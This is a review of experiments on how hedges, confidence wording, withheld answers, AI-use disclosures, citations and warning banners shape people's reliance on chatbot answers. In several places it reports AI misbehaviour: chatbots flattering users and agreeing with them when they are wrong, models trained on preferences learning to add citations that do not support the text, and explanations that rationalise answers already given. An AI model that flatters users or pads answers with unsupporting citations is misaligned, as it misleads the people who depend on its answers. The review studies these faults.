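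The researchers compared readers' confidence with the model's using two measures, calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people are 80% confident in a set of answers and 55% of those answers are right, the error for that set is 0.25. Discrimination here is the same measure as metacognitive sensitivity for confidence scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

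| | Model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

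With ordinary explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The overestimate may come partly from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident. The selection does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

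Longer explanations raised readers' confidence uniformly, without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Discrimination, the measure of this ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, which was not a reliable difference.

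The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, for instance, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, and of "sure" explanations when it was above 75%.

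They picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had a calibration error of 0.20 and discrimination of 0.65. Both are still better than with ordinary explanations, but the improvement in discrimination is only a little over half as large as with the chosen cut-offs.

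The instruction to sound unsure also changed the models' arguments. One "not sure" explanation about colliding carts raised doubts about their direction, and a shorter version ended with a different answer. Readers may have responded to these arguments rather than the hedge. But in a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching the wording to the models' confidence improved readers' judgements by similar amounts.

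Better judgements about the AI did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, 82% of which agreed with the model's. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy, because those who knew an answer was doubtful had nothing better to replace it with, whereas Kim's participants could look things up.

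Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations don't show a model's uncertainty. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also produce text that supports whatever answer it has already written. Neither experiment tested these reasons.

### When a hedge carries information

A hedge helps people judge an answer only if the AI hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it hedges 25 answers at random, about 80% of them will be right, the same as the rest. If it instead hedges 8 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, the hedged answers are right 40% of the time and the others 90%.

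A user who is right 60% of the time without the AI and ignores it whenever it hedges would get 84 answers right with the selective hedges (72 + 12), but only 75 with the random ones (60 + 15). Following every AI answer would give the user 80 right answers.

Poelitz and colleagues tested both well-placed and badly placed hedges. They showed 210 British adults recordings of a puzzle in which a person who could not see the board described pieces to GPT-4.1, which then selected and placed them. A description such as "the pink piece" might fit several pieces. The researchers call doubt about which one the person meant "referential uncertainty". Participants imagined being that person and decided whether to accept each move or step in. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece in 36% of the moves.

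| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

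With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, and participants who saw them did about as well as those who could see the board. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and a real product would not have those answers.

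A real product would have to place hedges using something like the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Hedges placed this way lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by 7, compared with the description alone. Discrimination between right and wrong moves did not improve and may have worsened, although the change was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than Kim's experiment provides that hedges can lower acceptance without improving decisions.

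The hedges failed because they gave almost no information about which moves were wrong. Of the 42 moves with a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. GPT-4.1's uncertainty increased when instructions were vague but barely changed when several pieces looked alike, even though it made many more mistakes in those cases. Participants still took the hedges seriously, accepting 49% of the correct moves that had one, compared with 87% of the same moves without one.

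Newer models do not solve the problem. Poelitz and colleagues tried a simple rule on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5: hedge whenever a model's uncertainty is above its median. The rule would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

A model that is unsure what someone means can also ask, though these models rarely did. Asking does not necessarily make people more careful about the answers. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones, from an assistant that had first asked about their preferences.

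### Withholding the answer

An AI can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Kim's participants still agreed with about half of the wrong answers that were hedged. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a first-person hedge were 11 points more accurate when the AI was right and 13 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, giving hedged answers is better than withholding them only if more than about 53% of them are right. However, the people without AI searched the web for nearly every question, and users who search less would have more to gain from a doubtful answer.

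Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and never learned which options were good.

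One group read that the AI would advise on every decision. The other read that the AI would, as a deliberate policy, advise only when its input was likely to help. This second group saw the message "No advice available" instead of a recommendation on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, everyone received a sound recommendation that differed from their own choice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

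The researchers withheld advice at random, not for the reason they had given, and all the advice in both groups was sound. Any difference between the groups on the last two decisions therefore comes from how people responded to a selective adviser, not from better advice.

| | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
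| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between people who considered themselves experts and people who didn't, although the 5-point drop in the second group could be due to chance. The accuracy of people's first choices did not predict their response, so self-perceived skill seems to have mattered more than actual skill.

Selective advice seems to have kept the self-described experts from losing interest in the AI. Early on, about 60% of those in each group whose first choice was poor accepted the advice. Later, acceptance fell to 41% when the AI always advised but was 67% when it sometimes withheld advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

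Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement, which becomes tiring. If they receive less advice, they might be more willing to consider it. People who are unsure of themselves have to work through the problem anyway, so withholding advice doesn't reduce their effort. Effort ratings on a 5-point scale fit this account, falling from 2.64 to 2.14 among the self-described experts and staying at 2.81 among the others.

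However, the researchers estimate that effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. They also measured effort after the decisions, so accepting more advice may have made the task feel easier.

The comparison has another weakness. In cases where one group received no advice, the AI advised the other to switch to the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well. Confident people may have tired of being contradicted rather than of being advised. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with confident participants and how much advice they later accepted, but there were too few of these participants to rule one out.

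Since every recommendation was sound, the experiment could not show whether people would also have accepted more bad advice. A system that withheld the answers most likely to be wrong would reduce that risk. In the example of the AI that gets 80 of 100 questions right, withholding the 20 answers with selective hedges would remove 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and 90% of the remaining answers would be right. Withholding 20 answers at random would remove about 16 right ones and leave the rest no more reliable.

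## Details of how AI was used, and links to sources

Hedges and confidence scores show how sure an AI is, while other disclosures show where an article or answer came from. Provenance details describe which steps used AI, which tools were involved, and who checked the result. Links to sources give readers the evidence for the claims. Publishers call both kinds of disclosure transparency, but they help readers in different ways.

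Suppose a news article states that rents in a city rose by 12%. A note that AI drafted the article and an editor approved it could help readers who know how often such articles are wrong, but few readers know that. The note would also be the same for every claim in the article. A link to the city's rent statistics lets readers check the figure. Mitrevska and colleagues make a similar point about source labels, which categorize an item without giving evidence about it.

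### A line or a paragraph about AI

Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested how readers react to different amounts of detail about an article's provenance in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026). They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed 34, excluding six who had failed to notice or read at least one disclosure. Each person read twelve short news articles, half on politics and half on lifestyle, over three sessions. ChatGPT had either lightly edited an existing article or used one to write most of a new article.

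Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, giving it a total score of 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to check its source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

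| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Source checks per 100 political articles | 37 | 42 | 54 |
| Source checks per 100 lifestyle articles | 25 | 41 | 38 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure hardly changed trust. The detailed disclosure lowered trust for lifestyle articles but not for political ones. It also lowered subscriptions, although the drop was statistically significant only when AI had written most of the articles.

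Participants checked sources 31 times per 100 articles without a disclosure, 41 times with a one-line disclosure and 46 times with a detailed one. The order of the sessions may explain part of the increase over no disclosure. Participants believed that their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them at first, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. The comparison between the one-line and detailed disclosures avoids this problem, but the difference is small and comes entirely from political articles.

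A disclosure that lowers trust and increases checking could be a success if readers had trusted the articles too much and the checks exposed errors. Suppose it raises checking from 31 to 46 per 100 articles, and every check of a faulty article reveals the fault. The 15 extra checks will catch 0.3 more faulty articles per 100 if 2% of articles are faulty, and 3 more if 20% are. But the disclosure also lowers trust in sound articles.

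Participants who spent a token in this experiment saw only the original news organisation's logo and its article's headline, which could hardly expose an error. Prajod and colleagues also did not compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was deserved. More participants gave curiosity as a reason for checking (22) than trust (19), so checking was not always a sign of doubt. Checking is the more promising of the two reactions, because a reader who opens a good source learns something about that article.

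For the lightly edited articles, the detailed disclosure also described more AI use than the one-line version. The single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. This may be why readers of the detailed version trusted the articles less. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred it.

### Tests with newsrooms

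Larger experiments suggest that detail can reassure readers. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond.

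Two experiments with online participants avoided that problem. In the larger one, 3,995 people read a story from a fictional news organisation with no label, a label saying no AI was used, or one of several labels disclosing AI use. The shortest disclosure said only that AI was used, and the others added how, whether a human had reviewed the result, and why. Confidence in the organisation rose with each addition, but was still highest among people who saw no label or the "no AI" label. The "no AI" label was false, since the researchers had drafted all the stories with AI.

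This result deserves more weight than Prajod and colleagues' result on whether detail itself lowers trust, because the sample was over a hundred times larger and the labels added information step by step. But, as with "reviewed by a doctor", readers could not check these reassurances, and careless editors could give them too.

Disclosures about using AI to transcribe interviews and analyse documents slightly but significantly lowered trust in the organisation. Disclosures about using it to draft the whole story also lowered trust on average, but not significantly. If readers were mainly judging the risk of error, one might expect drafting to worry them most.

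The other experiment, with 2,008 people, used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today with AI-assisted translations or summaries. The disclosures, which linked to each organisation's AI policy, did not significantly lower trust. The links may explain this result, but the organisations' familiar names or the milder uses of AI could equally explain it.

Many participants in Prajod's study wanted a short notice that they could open for more detail. This saves space, but people may miss it. In the second Trusting News experiment, over 80% of people noticed disclosures beside or below the article, while 44% noticed those that appeared only when the reader moved the mouse over a label.

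### Showing who did what

A picture of the work could be quicker to read than a paragraph, but it can mislead people about how much the AI did. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people two news articles, each in a version written mostly by a human and another written mostly by AI. Below each one, participants saw one of four disclosures:

- a short text;
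- a timeline of icons showing a person and a robot taking turns;
- a timeline of the five stages of producing an article, with a sparkle marking AI use;
- a chatbot with a menu of questions about how the article was made.

People mostly recognised which articles were mainly human and which were mainly AI. But in the mostly human articles, the person-and-robot timeline made the AI's share look larger. The odds of an answer nearer the AI end of the scale were about 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other formats. In the mostly AI articles, the timeline of stages made the human share look larger than the text or the chatbot did, although the evidence for this is weaker.

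Perhaps people counted the icons. A robot icon is the same size whether AI corrected the spelling or wrote the article, and each stage of production takes up the same space however much work it involves. The person-and-robot timeline also made people think that AI had done more of the fact-checking. A newsroom could therefore choose a format that makes its journalists seem to have done more of the work, without stating anything false. The chatbot gave the most in-depth information, but people spent about 150 seconds on each trial with it, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the other formats.

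### Simple and detailed labels in a Chinese school

Longer disclosures do not always give readers more useful information. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, 54 of whom completed valid questionnaires. The students saw social media replies from AI accounts and news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw simple labels and one saw detailed labels.

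On the replies, the simple label "AI social bots" increased trust in the account and willingness to interact with it. The detailed label added that a large language model powered the automated responses. This label did not significantly raise trust in the account, and it lowered trust in the platform compared with the simple label.

On the news posts, the label "Image is AI-generated" lowered trust. The detailed label, which explained that the AI had learned from many images and asked readers to be careful, made students less willing to share the posts. Half of the posts carried true news and half false, but these comparisons combine the two, so they don't show whether the labels helped students tell true news from false. The detailed label was unlikely to help with that, because it was the same on every post.

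The results are tentative because each group had so few students, but they suggest that the same kind of label can raise trust in a conversation and lower it in news.

### Content credentials

All these disclosures depend on the publisher's honesty. Content credentials are meant to make provenance harder to fake. A camera or editing program that supports them adds a record to the file, which can include who made it, when, and what edits they made. The record is cryptographically signed so that software can later check whether anyone has tampered with it. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains the main standard.

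*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested such provenance records with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated images and videos in a feed modelled on Twitter, then rated them again with provenance information added. The information lowered trust in deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one. Here provenance bears quite directly on whether the media is truthful, as it does for AI-generated pictures of news events.

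But some people also came to doubt media that was not deceptive. When the record was incomplete or invalid, participants trusted the content less, as if the picture itself were faulty. A genuine photograph can easily have an incomplete record, for instance because someone edited it with a program that does not support the standard. People can also trust a picture too much, since a genuine photograph with a complete, valid record can still have a false caption.

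Supporters hope that content credentials will raise trust in news organisations as well as expose fakes. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that they can raise confidence in verified content, and recommends using them first for material such as election information and official announcements. Kusters and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels raised trust in how newsrooms work, but that research concerns labels in general. Feng and colleagues measured trust in individual posts in an experiment, and found that showing provenance information often lowered it. The claim about news organisations is therefore plausible but has little direct support.

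*The Generative AI Paradox* also points out that credentials don't help if the tool used to make the content doesn't sign it, or if the file loses its record before reaching the viewer. In February 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) tracked how five platforms displayed the same AI-generated image with content credentials. LinkedIn showed a credentials icon automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label after the person posting the image chose to add one.

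### Sources that readers can open

Links to sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the source may contradict the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI that was right on half of them. Each of the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which participants could open, but they could not search the web themselves.

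The last column below shows how accurate people would be if the AI were right 90% of the time and they behaved the same way.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
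| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they helped regardless of how accurate the AI was. Few of the disclosures in earlier experiments had both effects.

Without sources or explanations, people followed the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The study used questions chosen because most people got them wrong in a pilot, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Sources might make less difference on easier questions.

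On these figures, showing sources alone gives the best results if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, people do better with both sources and an explanation, because the explanation leads them to accept more of the AI's correct answers.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened one for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who opened a link were usually wrong in these cases, possibly because they did not find the relevant passage.

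Participants also rated wrong answers as better justified when they came with links, which they had not necessarily read. The average rating was 3.90 out of 7 with links and no explanation, compared with 2.81 with neither. Links reduced how often participants followed wrong answers, but made them more confident in their own final answers, including on questions where the AI was wrong.

Contradictions within an explanation could also alert people to wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so differences between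 the questions may explain some of the gap. A tool that highlighted contradictions might help more people notice them.

### Citations that raise trust without support

The links in that experiment were good, but bad links can also raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 American adults, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust and willingness to share as much when the references were broken, invalid or invented as when they were valid.

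*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers less when the citations were random rather than valid. The researchers found the valid citations by searching the web for pages that matched what the chatbot had already written, so even these were not the basis for its answers.

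People could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 10% of answers with citations. Random citations no longer raised trust once people checked them. People then trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10, not a significant difference). People trusted answers less when they checked the citations, perhaps because they checked when they already had doubts.

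In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the one they preferred. Irrelevant citations predicted their choice almost as strongly as citations that supported a claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Models trained on such choices may learn to add citations whether or not the citations support the text.

People judging answers about scientific literature did better. In *SciArena* (2025), users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that human judges penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Readers can see that kind of mismatch without opening any sources. An irrelevant page with a plausible title is harder to spot because readers have to open it, and a reader in a hurry has little reason to do so.

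### How often people question answers in real conversations

Outside experiments, many chatbot answers mention evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin analysed chatbot answers and found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of them. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Their software sometimes mistook other wording for an appeal to authority, but even allowing for that, such appeals outnumbered web addresses by between 10 and 20 to one.

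Some links may have been lost when users exported or shared the conversations. But the gap shows why a measure of transparency should not give credit for phrases such as "according to an official report", since readers can't check a report that the answer doesn't identify.

Users asked for evidence and raised objections somewhat more often after answers that mentioned an authority or included a web address. This does not show that the references caused these reactions, since chatbots may cite more sources when the topic is contentious. The records also leave out clicks on links, so they miss some of the checking users did.

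The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task. This may be because technical mistakes are easier to notice. Users can tell that advice was wrong when their program still crashes, but they may not notice a false date in a finished essay.

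## Warnings about an AI system's known faults

Developers often know how their system tends to fail, even when they can't tell which answers are wrong. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and they tend to agree with the user. A developer can warn users about such a fault all the time or only where it is likely to occur. A constant warning is easy to provide because nobody has to assess each answer, but like any constant label, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

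### The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the most familiar standing warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two possible diagnoses. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

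Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. This result does not rule out an effect, because the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 8% and a rise to about 32%. Students rejected most of the advice even without the notice, which left little room for a warning to lower their reliance. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, neither accepting nor rejecting the advice was clearly a mistake.

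*To Rely or Not to Rely?* included both right and wrong advice. Its 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. A standing disclaimer improved the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. Perhaps this is because readers can check an argument against the text of the question but can't count the jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Two questions of each kind are too few to be sure.

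*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can raise trust because some people take them as a sign of honesty. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short advisory texts about finance, medicine or AI with no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or a banner at the top. The evidence for the rise in trust is a handful of written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

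Participants' ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them add little evidence. The ratings were 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so people evidently could not report this influence accurately. The difference of 0.28 points also has a margin of error of about 0.37, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate.

### A banner that warns of flattery

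A warning about a specific fault gives people more to act on than a general notice. Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Users are unlikely to notice this as it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of people who had talked to a flattering chatbot described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those whose chatbot did not flatter.

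Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning protects people from this flattery. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Each participant sent eight messages. Some saw no banner, and others saw one of three above the whole conversation:

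- "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a warning that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, with a further sentence stating that this harms people's social relationships and well-being.

Participants then rated the chatbot, their own behaviour, and their intention to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the ratings differed from those given with no banner, in standard deviations. Moral trust is about whether the chatbot seems honest and well-meaning, and performance trust is about whether it seems capable and reliable.

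| | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
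| Intention to make amends | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Telling people that the chatbot is AI had no measurable effect. This matters for policy because recent legislation on companion chatbots, including California's, relies partly on this kind of notice. The two flattery warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. An effect of −0.18 standard deviations means that the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who saw no banner.

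Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the AI but not its influence on them. Influence, meaning the AI's effect on what people believe or do, is broader than reliance, because a flattering chatbot can make someone more confident that they are right without recommending anything.

The evidence that the warnings were ineffective is stronger for the intention to make amends than for the belief in being right. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about and decided to accept a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. For the intention to make amends, the harsher warning met this test, with a possible improvement of at most 0.09, while the milder one narrowly failed, at 0.17. For the belief in being right, both warnings failed, because the intervals included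 improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated falls in that belief (0.08 and 0.09) were also close to the fall in performance trust (0.11), which was statistically significant. The warnings may therefore have slightly weakened people's belief that they were right.

The fall in trust may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. People who had just used the chatbot under a banner about its bias towards agreeing with users could simply repeat the banner when asked how objective the chatbot was. They could not answer questions about the conflict that way.

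### Why opinion can change without influence

One of three explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that a warning changes people's considered judgement of the chatbot, while flattery works through their feelings. A shopper may know that the salesperson compliments everyone and still like the coat more. In the experiment, neither flattery warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not vary those feelings separately, so they could not test whether flattery works through them.

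Another explanation is that people do not apply a general warning to themselves. They may accept that chatbots flatter users but believe the chatbot agreed with them because they were right. The word "may" in the banner makes this easy to believe because it allows for exceptions.

The last explanation is that learning about the fault makes people less careful by giving them a false sense that they understand the system and can correct for it. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that people who saw the warnings trusted the chatbot less, although people can distrust a flatterer and still believe flattery won't affect them.

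Another, simpler explanation may be that participants heard mostly one side of the story. The researchers had told the chatbot not to suggest any action unless the participant asked about one, so most people probably heard several reasons why they had behaved well and little about how the other person saw the situation. A warning can make them discount those reasons, but it can't supply the other person's view. The reasons may also have seemed good regardless of who gave them, much as political messages persuaded readers despite an AI label. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot itself to present several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side.

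A much smaller study found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with the tool than with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44), but did not detectably rely on it less. Several made few edits because they were short of time, so the experiment could easily have missed a change in reliance.

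### What the flattery experiment leaves open

Every participant in the banner experiment talked to a flattering chatbot. Without a group that talked to an unflattering one, we can't tell how much the flattery influenced people, how much of that influence a warning could have removed, or whether trust fell to the level the chatbot deserved. Earlier experiments with such a group found that flattery raised trust and made people less willing to repair a conflict, but those experiments had different participants. A better design would add the two comparison chatbots used in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a neutral one that presents several perspectives and a challenging one that questions the user's view.

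The experiment also used a single model for a single conversation. A person who saw the banner every day might learn to recognise flattery or stop noticing the banner.

The chatbot's instructions made it more one-sided than the chatbots people usually encounter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) studied a model with a typical level of flattery, which advised 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered people and gave more reasons for what they already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their first leanings, contrary to what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. More flattery weakened this effect, but the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery.

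In the banner experiment, the chatbot agreed with everyone, so its agreement carried no information and people would have been right to ignore it. But if an ordinary chatbot's advice usually corrects people's first leanings, a warning that made them discount all of it would keep them closer to those leanings.

### Warnings and endorsements for particular cases

A warning can avoid lowering trust uniformly if it appears only where the fault is likely. An algorithm that learns from past data is usually most reliable on cases that resemble that data. Suppose a program has learned to price houses from examples of 50 to 250 square metres. Its price for a 120-square-metre house should need little correction, but its price for a 600-square-metre house may need a lot.

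In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an algorithm's predictions for ordinary cases (inliers) and unusual ones (outliers). They found that people adjusted both kinds by amounts that were too similar. Participants who saw a mixture of the two were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. People seem to have less trouble correcting the algorithm than knowing when it needs a small correction and when it needs a large one.

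In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement on inliers, which told people that the case was within the range of the algorithm's training data, reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when some cases lay just outside that range.

An invented example shows how the two messages serve different purposes. Suppose the ideal adjustment is 2 for an ordinary case and 20 for an unusual one, and nine in ten cases are ordinary.

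| What the person sees | Adjustment, ordinary case | Adjustment, unusual case | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| A standing warning on every case | 14 | 14 | 11.4 |
| A warning on unusual cases | 8 | 17 | 5.7 |
| A warning on unusual cases and an endorsement on ordinary ones | 3 | 17 | 1.2 |

The standing warning brings the person closer to the ideal on the rare unusual cases but further from it on the common ordinary ones. The warning shown only on unusual cases removes most of the error there, but the person still needlessly adjusts the ordinary predictions. Only the endorsement of ordinary predictions stops this, and it helps more when ordinary cases are more common.

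In the experiment, adding endorsements to warnings cut the remaining error by about a fifth, from 65% of its original size to 51%. In principle, the endorsements were almost redundant, because if every outlier carries a warning, a case without one must be an inlier. People apparently do not draw the full conclusion from a missing warning, so it helps to state it.

Even together, the two messages probably did not solve the problem. If the percentages from the first two experiments can be combined, people who saw both would still have been about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

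### What a system must know to place a warning

A developer can warn about outliers without knowing which predictions are wrong, by recording the range of each feature in the training data and comparing every new case with it. This is easy for features such as house size or age, but it misses unusual combinations. For example, a job applicant's age of 25 and experience of 20 years may each be ordinary, but together they are probably a typing error. The check also misses mistakes on cases that look normal. People warned that the algorithm may be wrong still need some knowledge of their own to correct its prediction, because the warning does not show whether the prediction is too high or too low.

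A language model's training text has no such simple range. Developers can instead use the model's own uncertainty to decide where to place hedges, but hedges that researchers placed this way did little to help people spot wrong moves in a puzzle.

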